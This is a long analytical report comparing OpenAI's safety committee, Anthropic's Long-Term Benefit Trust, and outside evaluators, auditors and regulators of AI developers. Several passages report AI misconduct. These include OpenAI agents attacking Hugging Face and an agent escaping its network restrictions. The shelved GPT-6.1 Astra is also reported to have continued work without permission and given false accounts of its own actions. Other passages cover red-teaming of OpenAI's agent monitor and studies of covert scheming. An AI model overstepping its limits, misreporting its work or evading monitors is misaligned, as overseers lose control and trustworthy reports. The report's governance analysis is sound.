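The best evidence that the committee changes decisions comes from Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, who testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's unsuccessful suit against OpenAI. In the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more data before its final review, and waiting for it had delayed the release. He said nobody had pushed back.

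Kolter made the claim under oath, and it is specific enough for other witnesses to contradict. It meets part of the test that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for any company that says someone can stop it, because there is a named person, a count and a power that the committee has used. But Kolter did not identify the models or explain what worried the committee, and there is no public record of how long the delays lasted or whether the models changed during them.

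The absence of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, that the committee asked only for delays management could easily accept, or both. The requests for data are in some ways more encouraging than the formal delays, because they suggest that the committee does not simply accept the first report it receives.

In September 2026 the committee faced its hardest known decision, on releasing GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had classed the model as critical in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find new weaknesses in well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without human help. OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September. If the committee makes the final decision on releases, it cleared Astra, but OpenAI has not published the committee's reasons, any conditions it set or any dissent. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports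 that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Outsiders don't know whether the committee had those results when it decided.

Astra also reached customers seven weeks after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation of that attack. Learning how the company's controls had failed gave the committee some reason to be strict about the next model. Perhaps it was, since OpenAI gave the public a version with tighter limits on cyber work than the one it gave selected testers. OpenAI also has not disclosed whether the committee asked for those limits.

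### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. While working at OpenAI, he helped develop one of the main methods for training language models. He left in 2021 and founded a research centre that studied how to tell whether a model might threaten its developers. He does not sit on the company's board, so his appointment met the requirement in clause 14 seven weeks before the deadline.

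Christiano is unusually pessimistic about AI risk for a director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he discussed AI systems permanently escaping human control and put the risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He also said that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that the world should judge developers by behaviour it can verify.

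Adding one strict member may not change what the committee approves. Suppose its four earlier members would accept risks of up to 2, 4, 6 and 8 per cent, and it decides by simple majority. Approval takes three votes, so the committee's threshold is 4 per cent. If a fifth member joins who accepts no more than 1 per cent, approval still takes three votes and the same three members can supply them, so the threshold stays at 4 per cent. The same happens with other numbers, as long as no more than one of the first four is stricter than the newcomer.

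Christiano's influence would therefore have to come from persuading his colleagues or noticing things they would miss. The second seems quite likely. Of the four members OpenAI named in 2024, Kolter was the only academic specialist in machine learning. The others were D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. A second person who can read raw test results, and has reasons to distrust them, makes it less likely that the committee and management will make the same mistake.

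### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, says the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised limits and for telling users what it had done. According to Mint, it sometimes continued projects without asking permission, used outside tools unsafely, and gave false accounts of its own actions. It was also less likely than earlier models to give up on hard tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between giving up and these other faults.

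Every public explanation has come from management, and none of the statements reported in the press mentions the committee. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls the decision "seemingly unilateral". Management most likely made the decision, as the Preparedness Framework provides. The committee may still have influenced it by asking for the extra tests or by telling management privately that it would refuse. Management might also have expected a refusal and withdrawn the model first, which is plausible because the committee had already delayed two other models and had just gained a member who considers the risks acute. People outside OpenAI would need the dates of the tests, the decision and the committee's meetings to tell which account is right.

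Management also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. A model that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, and business customers would have complained. But OpenAI was trying to raise $30 billion and would have liked a new model to show investors. A company concerned only with the next month's revenue might well have released it with a warning.

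If management acted alone, the episode is evidence that its threshold for withholding a model is lower than critics assume. The episode is then not evidence in the committee's favour, since management would have kept the same model inside the company without a committee. Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but objects that a private company should not make it. His objection applies to the committee too, because its members answer to a nonprofit board on which the chief executive sits.

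### Overlapping boards, missing staff and an undefined remit

The critics' first complaint is that the two boards overlap. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the restructuring after one year, counts 11 directors on the nonprofit's board, nine of whom also direct the company. When the nonprofit supervises the company, most of its directors are therefore supervising themselves. One advantage of the overlap is that the nonprofit's directors know whatever the company's directors know, but those who serve on both boards must keep two sets of duties separate. Clause 21 requires yearly training on how to do this, from outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer.

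Several directors have business ties to OpenAI. The *Report Card* lists a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all hold shares. D'Angelo's stake is the most troubling for safety oversight, because OpenAI named him to the safety committee in 2024 and a chipmaker gains when OpenAI trains and sells more models. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reports that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY joined in July, and Not For Private Gain notes that both companies are important OpenAI customers. This conflict looks milder than the first, since a bank that buys AI services does not obviously want dangerous ones. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO* describes the two appointments as part of an effort to strengthen governance after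 Altman's dismissal. Vince now chairs the audit committee, though financial expertise does little for decisions about models.

OpenAI can fairly reply that Altman is the only director who works for the company, and that clause 15 requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent. But under that clause, the company's board itself judges whether a member's outside interests compromise their independence. The way directors are chosen is another weakness. Apart from Altman, D'Angelo is the only current director who joined the nonprofit's board before Altman became chief executive in 2019. By the measure Coles and colleagues apply to ordinary companies, nearly the whole board is therefore co-opted. That measure may be a little unfair to Christiano, who joined to press for more caution.

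The second complaint is that the committee has no known staff, though its members all have other work and the company has thousands of employees. Clause 13 obliges the company to lend the nonprofit people and technology free of charge, and if the two disagree about what the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides. The board could therefore overrule a refusal by the company, so if the committee lacks staff, either the board has not asked for them or it has asked and nobody has announced the result. The *Report Card* overstates the memorandum in claiming that it requires the nonprofit to staff the committee properly, since clause 13 covers only the nonprofit's reasonable needs.

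Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked at the Musk trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. He testified that the company "does AI research and ensures safety", and he called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation. This correctly describes who does the research, but a nonprofit that leaves safety to the company has no independent way to check it. In 2024 OpenAI promised the committee regular contact with the company's safety teams, which is better than briefings from executives alone. The *Report Card* criticises OpenAI for since dissolving several of those teams, including the one responsible for preparedness, so the committee may have fewer specialists to ask.

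The critics' third complaint, that nobody knows what "safety and security" covers, is the most important. If the phrase covers only releases, the committee had no right to approve the tests in which agents attacked Hugging Face. If it also covers training and internal use, the committee could have demanded a say in all the decisions of May, June and July, and someone should explain why it apparently did not. The same phrase determines which decisions the directors must make without regard to profit under clause 8. OpenAI could quickly settle the question by publishing the contract.

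The *Report Card* adds that OpenAI removed safety from its mission statement. However, clause 3 preserves the mission set out in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain, which is critical of OpenAI, found no public change to the mission since the restructuring. Dropping the word "safety" from other descriptions of the mission may reveal something about attitudes, but it would not release the directors from clause 8.

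Clause 17 requires OpenAI to report on progress towards its mission at least once a year. The first report, due by about the end of October 2026, was supposed to address some of these questions. OpenAI had not published it when Not For Private Gain wrote in September, and it is not clear whether it has since. The company's fullest recent reply to its critics is an essay of 30 November. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* summarises the essay as saying that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future. The essay describes management's intentions and does not change the committee's powers.

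Lévesque (2026) makes a more sweeping criticism in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, which compares OpenAI with Anthropic and Google, an ordinary for-profit company. She argues that all three put money first when it conflicts with their mission, whatever their legal form. OpenAI's pauses in training and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra are at least partial exceptions, but management announced all of them, so they do not show that OpenAI's unusual structure makes the difference. The financial pressure she describes is also growing. Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says* reports that in November the company had raised less than half of the $30 billion it wanted, had lowered its target to $20 billion and still hoped to go public in 2027.

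### Whether a refusal would hold

If the committee refused a release and management went ahead anyway, the nonprofit could sue the company for breaking the contract behind clause 9. The nonprofit's board would presumably decide whether to sue, and nine of its members are also directors of the company. California's attorney general could also go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without the attorney general's written consent. This is an improvement on 2023, when the directors did not have the backing of a public official with a signed agreement.

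The attorney general would first have to learn that the safety committee had refused a release or that management had ignored it, and no clause requires anyone to tell him. Senior company staff must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of a different nonprofit committee twice a year, but a model can reach the public in a day. Kolter could presumably call him, and California's attorney general, who has already opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, would probably take the call.

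Management would be more likely to bypass the committee than to defy it. The memorandum sets no fixed terms for the committee's members and, apart from the rule about the chair, does not prevent the nonprofit's board from replacing them. The board must notify the attorney general before making material changes to the committee's authority, but it does not need his approval. Abolishing the committee's power to halt a release would breach clause 11, but appointing three members who are more relaxed about risk would not.

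Investors have less power. According to Not For Private Gain's statement, they can remove the company's directors through a two-thirds vote of shareholders, but no more than a third of the board in any year. If every share carries one vote and the nonprofit keeps its 26 per cent, investors would need about nine tenths of the remaining shares to reach two thirds without the nonprofit. Even then, the directors would lose only their seats at the company, and any who served on the safety committee would stay on it.

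| Condition | November 2023 | Since October 2025 | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Met: the outside directors held no shares and disagreed with management | Partly met: profit may not count, but business ties and selection pull the other way | How the committee votes, and what its members own |
| Information | Missing, if Toner is right | Doubtful: the chair sees the company board's papers, but no known staff check them | What the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack |
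| Timing | Not tested | Met for public releases, unproven for training and internal use | What "safety and security" covers |
| Enforcement | Missing: staff and Microsoft forced a reversal | Stronger on paper, and untested against a management that objects | The terms of the approval contract |

Kolter's testimony makes it more likely than not that the committee changes the outcome of some releases, at least their timing. There is no public evidence that it has changed anything at the earlier steps, and a committee of part-time directors could not do so in an emergency. Mint reports that when an agent got round its network restrictions on 20 September, monitoring software raised the alarm after 15 minutes and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The committee could influence such a case only through rules it had approved beforehand, such as a rule that a run stops automatically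 at the first alarm and resumes only with the committee's consent.

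## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust lets outsiders help choose the company's directors, whereas OpenAI's safety committee has a say over individual models. The Trust is meant to have five trustees, none with a financial stake in Anthropic. It holds a special share that lets it elect and remove directors, and those directors hold a majority of board seats. The trustees also get advance notice of certain major actions, but they have no known veto over model releases.

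Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its prospectus sets out who controls which votes, and shows that the company's seven founders matter at least as much as the trust.

### Why Anthropic created the trust

When Anthropic explained the trust in 2023, it noted that stockholders in ordinary companies can elect, remove and sue directors, who often receive part of their pay in shares. Becoming a public benefit corporation did not change that, so Anthropic created a stockholder that had no interest in profit and that most directors would eventually answer to. It expected the trustees to leave everyday business alone but make sure, for example, that the company's leaders had good reason to test future models for catastrophic risk.

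Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three of the lawyers who designed the trust, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a purpose trust, which pursues a stated aim instead of serving named beneficiaries. Its aim is the same as the company's, so the trustees have to balance investors' profits against the mission and the interests of the people Anthropic affects. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, are not allowed to consider stockholders' profits in safety matters. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive.

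### Who fills the seven seats

Most accounts, including Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), say the trust chooses four of the seven directors. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that one of those four seats comes with a condition.

| Seats | Who chooses the director |
|---|---|
| Three | The trust alone |
| One | The trust nominates, but the board's nominating committee must consent to any appointment or removal |
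| Three | Stockholders, among whom the founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes |

HeadTopics adds that the founders will probably control the nominating committee. They could not do so at most listed companies. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report, explains that Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from needing an independent nominating committee because the trust elects most of the board, which makes Anthropic a "controlled company". Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee. The trust's power over the board thus helped give management a say over the trust's fourth director.

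The director in that seat would cast the deciding vote if the trust's other three directors wanted to stop a release and the three elected by stockholders wanted to go ahead. This seventh director had to be acceptable to both the trust and the founders, and so will probably be less strict than the people the trust chose freely. Once appointed, however, they are very secure, because the trust cannot remove them without the committee's consent.

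A tied vote or an empty seat on the board would favour management. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to leave release decisions to the board. If no such rule exists, management can proceed with a release without a board vote, and directors who want to stop it need four votes.

### The founders' half of the votes

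A company called Founder LLC holds a single Class F share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that the share's weight adjusts when Anthropic issues new stock, so the founders keep that percentage. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the share, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, cannot direct it alone. Four votes are usually enough, though some decisions require more. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders.

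The founders wanted the share because they own little of the company. Amodei holds about 2 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, so under ordinary voting outside investors could have outvoted the founders. The founders' control can help safety. The law professor Stavros Gadinis, in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, recalls that Twitter's directors could not lawfully turn down Elon Musk's very high offer just because they distrusted him. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to refuse, and investors with less than half the votes cannot replace them for doing so. Eleven days after the listing, Anthropic announced that it had postponed training its next model, a delay that impatient investors might otherwise have resisted.

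But the founders also run the company. Their votes protect management from investors but leave the public just as dependent on management's judgement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, but they still have a lot to gain from a rising share price. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected, a founder with a 2 per cent stake would have $30 billion in equity and keep $6 billion after fulfilling the pledge.

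This control can end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment. The trust would keep its seats, and ordinary shareholders would elect the other three directors.

### Who can change or end the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and built in ways to alter it. The trustees and the stockholders can change it by agreement. A large enough majority of stockholders can also change the trust, or take away its powers, without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues call this a failsafe that protects investors from the trustees.

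Neither they nor Anthropic gave the size of the majority in 2023. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an essay based on charter documents obtained from the State of Delaware, later examined the voting thresholds. Longterm Wiki (2026) summarises those that applied from November 2025. One route required 85 per cent of the company's voting power, and the other required at least 75 per cent of the founders' own voting stock. The founders' holdings are almost equal, judging by the list in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so the second route needed at least six of the seven founders.

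Before the listing, outsiders would have struggled to reach 85 per cent. The seven founders each held slightly under 2 per cent, or just under 14 per cent together, so their opponents would have needed nearly every other share, including employees' shares. If some of the large investors' stock already carried no votes, the founders' share of the vote was higher and may have been enough to block a change.

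If the 85 per cent threshold is now measured using the same votes as general shareholder matters, outside investors cannot reach it without the founders, because everyone other than Founder LLC together holds at most 49.9 per cent. The founders could reach it by winning about 70 per cent of the remaining votes (34.9 ÷ 49.9).

However, the listing may have replaced this test. Libnanews notes that the trust's share has its own conditions for amendment. The new Class E shares also give employees votes on certain special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. After a close reading of the filing, the blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

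If that is right, the power to end the trust has moved from investors to employees. They might protect the trust, since those who have pledged the most stock probably care more than most about the mission. But the causes they support get more money when the share price rises, much as Hershey's school does when Hershey sells more chocolate.

The right to enforce the trust's terms in court is also limited to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Trustees might therefore be more likely to be sued for pushing too hard than for doing nothing, because the people who can sue are the ones they are meant to check. A patient stockholder who cares about safety could still sue them for doing nothing. Separately, the listing has made it much cheaper for stockholders to sue Anthropic's directors over their public benefit duty.

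### From a trustee's worry to a cancelled release

Suppose Anthropic's management plans to release a model with a 5 per cent chance of causing disaster, and the trustees would accept no more than 2 per cent. Four things have to happen for the trust to stop the release.

| Who has to act | What has to happen | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees | They learn of the risk and object | Nobody tells them (information) |
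| Directors | At least four agree with the trustees | The directors share management's threshold (incentives) |
| The board | It votes before the release | Nothing requires the release to wait (timing) |
| Management and founders | They obey, and leave the trust in place | They bypass the board or rewrite the trust's powers (enforcement) |

If each of the four steps had a 70% chance of succeeding, given that the earlier ones had succeeded, the trust would stop about a quarter of the releases it wanted to stop (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). If the trustees held a veto themselves, they would not need to persuade directors.

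The trustees have fairly good rights to information. Under their agreement with the company, they can request anything reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse for certain purposes, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense, but neither is a plausible reason to withhold a model's test results. However, the trustees have to know what to ask for. They have a right to advance notice of certain actions by the board, but this may not cover a release that management decides on by itself. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main policy on catastrophic risk, partly filled this gap. It let the chief executive and another executive decide whether to release a more dangerous model, but required them to inform the board and the trust before going ahead. The blog thesythesis.ai claims in *The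 Filing* that the trust can also request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. That would be a valuable power, but no stronger source confirms it.

The trustees cannot give a director orders. Each director has a legal duty to decide independently how to balance profit against the public benefit. The trust can replace its three directors if it dislikes their decision to release a model, but the replacements would arrive after the model was in use. The trust's influence over any one release therefore depends mainly on whom it appointed long before.

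The trust also cannot dismiss anyone in management. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed this in December 2023 for TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no such power in the prospectus. A majority of the board could presumably dismiss the chief executive, as at any company. But if the other three directors supported him, that majority would need the vote of the director the nominating committee consented to.

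### How the trust has used its powers

The trust was slow to appoint directors. In 2023 Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the trust's rights reached their final stage in November 2024. Anthropic did not announce a trust-appointed majority until 14 April 2026, 17 months later, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

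Even then it was unclear who made up the majority. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, tried to identify the trust's four directors in mid-2026. Three were Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and the software executive Jay Kreps. Kingston first thought the fourth was Chris Liddell, a former White House official who had joined in February, but later thought Anthropic was probably counting Daniela Amodei. If he is right, the trust's majority depended on the company's own president. Kreps then left on 22 May. By Kingston's count, the trust had appointed three of the six remaining directors, so it can have a majority of the board's authorised seats without having a majority of the sitting directors.

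The trustees have changed too. Of the original five, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, was still there in mid-2026. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, a foreign policy specialist, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Anthropic (2026) had announced a fourth trustee in January, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, but Kingston's list omits him. Those who left include Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. Kingston thinks the current trustees' expertise covers foreign policy and economic disruption better than the danger of losing control of AI, though Bernanke has endorsed a book that warns of human extinction from superintelligence. The trustees could hire experts or consult Anthropic's own, but if they cannot understand a test report without help, they depend more on whoever explains it to them.

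Anthropic first offered Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected organisations, and trustees reportedly encouraged it to do so. This is the strongest reported sign of their influence. If so, they heard about the model early enough to give advice. But management had its own reasons for caution, including its reputation and the risk of lawsuits, and might have chosen the same rollout without their advice. To tell whether the advice changed anything, an investigator would need to know what management planned before the trustees gave it.

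### The end of the pledge to pause

In its earlier scaling policies, Anthropic promised to pause training or release if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise for cases where Anthropic has no significant lead over its competitors. This was probably the most important change to the company's safety rules since it created the trust, so it is a good test of both the board and the trustees.

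The previous version required the board to approve changes in consultation with the trust. If Anthropic followed it, the trustees gave their views before the directors voted for the new policy. It is not clear what the trustees advised or whether any director objected. For 15 months the trust had been entitled to elect a majority of the board, but Anthropic had not yet announced that it had done so, and Liddell had been on the board for only 11 days.

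The trustees may have agreed with the change, perhaps because they expected rivals to release equally dangerous models anyway. If so, they had come to share management's view on the decision where an independent threshold would have mattered most. If they objected, the board overruled them or never heard their objections, and they did not replace enough directors to reverse the decision. Neither possibility suggests the trust changed the outcome, though the trustees could have softened the new policy in drafts that nobody outside the company has seen.

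The change also removed a rule that directors could have enforced. Without a written commitment to pause, a director who wants to delay a training run must argue from general principles against colleagues who can point to a competitor. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by itbb, considers five possible checks on Anthropic's next training run, including the scaling policy, customers, and suppliers of computing power, and dismisses all except the trust.

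### Three views of the trust's power

Sceptics think the trust may be powerless. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* made that suggestion early on, when nobody outside the company knew how many votes it would take to abolish the trust. Sceptics now have more evidence. The trust appointed directors late, lost its specialists in AI safety and did not visibly resist the end of the pledge. The listing then gave the founders votes that make it hard for the trust to win against them. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance but not for AI safety.

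Anthropic argues that appointing directors is enough. A board hires the chief executive, approves major policies and can intervene at any point, so whoever picks the directors influences every decision without reviewing each one. Anthropic's directors could also stop a training run or the internal use of a model, which avoids a weakness of OpenAI's committee, whose known role centres on releases. The argument depends on the trust choosing directors who would intervene at a lower level of risk than management would. Narasimhan has spent years in an industry where regulators refuse products, which is some reason to expect caution from him, but neither he nor Hastings is known for opposing risky AI releases.

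Fried and Reiter argue that stockholders' power to end the trust makes it workable because it keeps the trustees reasonable. Anthropic similarly argued in 2023 that nobody should expect to get such a design right at the first attempt. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, made a version of the argument to nervous investors and customers after OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman. In TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, he recalls assuring them that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who talked to the company while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that it could happen there.

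The listing weakens Fried and Reiter's defence, because they were thinking of investors as the people who could end the trust. If the founders and employees now hold that power, it belongs partly to the executives whose releases the trust might oppose. A mistaken refusal would still be easy to correct, but management could use the same votes to overturn a correct one. The trust's best protection is probably the harm this would do to the founders' reputation, because employees and the press would notice, and a company that sells itself on safety would look dishonest.

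Some observations would help to decide between these views.

| What outsiders might observe | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Trust-appointed directors vote differently from the founders on a risky release | Appointing directors changes decisions |
| The trust replaces a director who always agreed with management | The trustees care how their directors vote |
| The trust leaves seats empty, or mostly picks people the founders suggested | The sceptics are right about the trust's independence |
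| The founders lose an argument with the board and leave the trust alone | The power to end the trust is compatible with real oversight |
| The founders and employees reduce the trust's powers after a refusal | The trust works only while management agrees with it |

Unanimous votes or an absence of refusals would reveal little about whether the trust changes Anthropic's decisions. Anthropic could make this easier to judge by publishing the trust agreement, the conditions for amending the trust and the dates on which trustees received the test results for each major release. Publishing these would not reveal how to build a dangerous model.

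### The verdict on each condition

The trust's strongest point is its trustees' incentives, since they have no financial stake and choose their own successors. But a trustee's vote does not stop a release, and less is known about the directors whose votes might stop one. An investigator should check how much Anthropic stock each director receives and whether the founders recommended that director.

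The trust partly meets the condition on information. The trustees can ask for almost anything that matters, but they have few specialists to tell them what to ask for, and outsiders do not know how often they have asked. The board's safety and risk committee might do better, but the Standard lists its members as Narasimhan and Liddell, neither of whom is an AI researcher.

Anthropic's design has more potential than OpenAI's on timing, because the board's authority covers training and internal use as well as release. It may be weaker in practice, because no known rule requires the directors to vote before a dangerous step, and the trust's power to replace directors takes effect too slowly to stop a release that is days away.

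The trust's ability to enforce its powers is now very secure against outside investors but weak against the founders, who have influence over the decisive board seat and, with the employees, can probably overrule the trust altogether. A dissenting founder could change this, because Founder LLC acts by majority, and so could employees who refused to go along.

No public evidence shows that the trust has changed a risky decision at Anthropic, and the advice on Mythos is the only possible example. The trust probably has some influence over who sits on the board and what management hears before a release. If the founders were united and determined to release a model, the trust would probably not stop them.

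## Outside evaluators, auditors and regulators of AI developers

OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust are each part of the structure of the company they oversee. In the autumn of 2026 the two companies also gave independent researchers access and signed a White House accord that promises outside audits. Illinois, California and the European Union have turned to legislation. In principle, an evaluator forms its own view of a model, an auditor checks whether a company keeps to its stated controls, and a regulator has legal power over the company. Companies use these titles loosely, so an investigator has to check the terms each outsider works under.

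### METR inside Anthropic

On 12 September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, known as embedded evaluators, permanent access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's first choice did not look very independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business Faculty would do the work, and would pay it directly. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, so a harsh report could cost Accenture much more than its fee. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

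METR, the nonprofit that examined the Hugging Face attack, has a better claim to independence. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, says that six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the redacted text. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. This helps METR learn about tests it would not otherwise know to ask about.

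METR accepts no payment for assessing risks, but developers give it access to their models and free use of them, so it still depends on their goodwill. METR admits in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which describes an earlier pilot, that its need for good working relationships affected the project's design and how hard it resisted redactions. It offered companies a way to leave silently and left out some unflattering claims. Few auditors are this open about such pressures. An evaluator that fears losing access may soften its reports, just as a director who fears losing her seat approves riskier releases.

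Six people is also a small team. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who expects them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with what Anthropic produces. He is right that they cannot cover everything, but a small team that picks its own sample can still detect misreporting, as the random repeat readings did in Gujarat. METR's freedom to choose what it examines therefore probably matters more than the team's size.

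METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic before it began working inside the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a survey about how people used the company's models. Such a review starts from an argument Anthropic has already written, much as a nurse in a primed check starts from a colleague's answer. With access to internal systems, METR should be able to start from the evidence instead.

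The public does not know whether METR's presence has changed a release. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, notes that Anthropic released two new frontier models in November, a few weeks after METR's team arrived. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

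### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi approves of the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI gives assessors access to some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs, so it can limit what an assessor finds by defining the task narrowly.

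Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether a model could secretly work against its developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

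If an engineer told Apollo that managers had ignored a warning about an evaluation, Apollo could not publish the claim without other evidence. This rule guards against gossip and misunderstanding. But the public's biggest questions about the Hugging Face attack are what staff noticed in May and June and what their managers decided, and employees' testimony is the most likely source of answers to such questions.

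The agreements are stronger on timing, because the first assessments concentrate on models in training and internal use, which a veto over release does not cover. METR reported on 22 October that, in an earlier exercise with such access, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. If OpenAI fixes them, the exercise will have made its agents easier to control even though no one had a veto.

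### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page voluntary agreement of 29 September. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

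The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's main clauses. Each company promises to have internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The outside auditor assesses only whether the controls "are operating as intended". A company could intend to release models with a 5 per cent risk of disaster, run every control as designed and receive a clean audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not provide for a common auditor or a single testing method. Each company can choose its own, and outsiders will have trouble comparing the results.

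The board committee could be more powerful, because directors can give orders to management. But OpenAI already had such a committee, and formal independence may not mean much at other companies. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can replace any director.

One sign that the accord has had an effect is that OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under it. OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, and thezvi reads this omission as a possible retreat from the pledge. The accord may therefore have helped bring four assessors into OpenAI while also giving the company a promise that is easier to keep than Altman's.

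### Audits in Illinois and California

SB 315 in Illinois requires annual audits from 2028. Unlike the accord, this is a legal duty that a company cannot drop when it becomes inconvenient. But if a developer finishes a new model every 120 days, a yearly audit covers three models, the oldest finished about eight months before the year ends, and comes too late to stop any of them. An audit that reveals skipped tests could still make the company treat the fourth model more carefully if managers expect a bad report to have consequences.

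California's SB 813 provides for a registry of auditors. A registry can exclude people who lack the skills, and the threat of removal gives the others a reason to be honest. But the threat of losing their certificates did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest. A registry would do more to keep auditors honest if the state also assigned them from it at random and paid them from a common fund.

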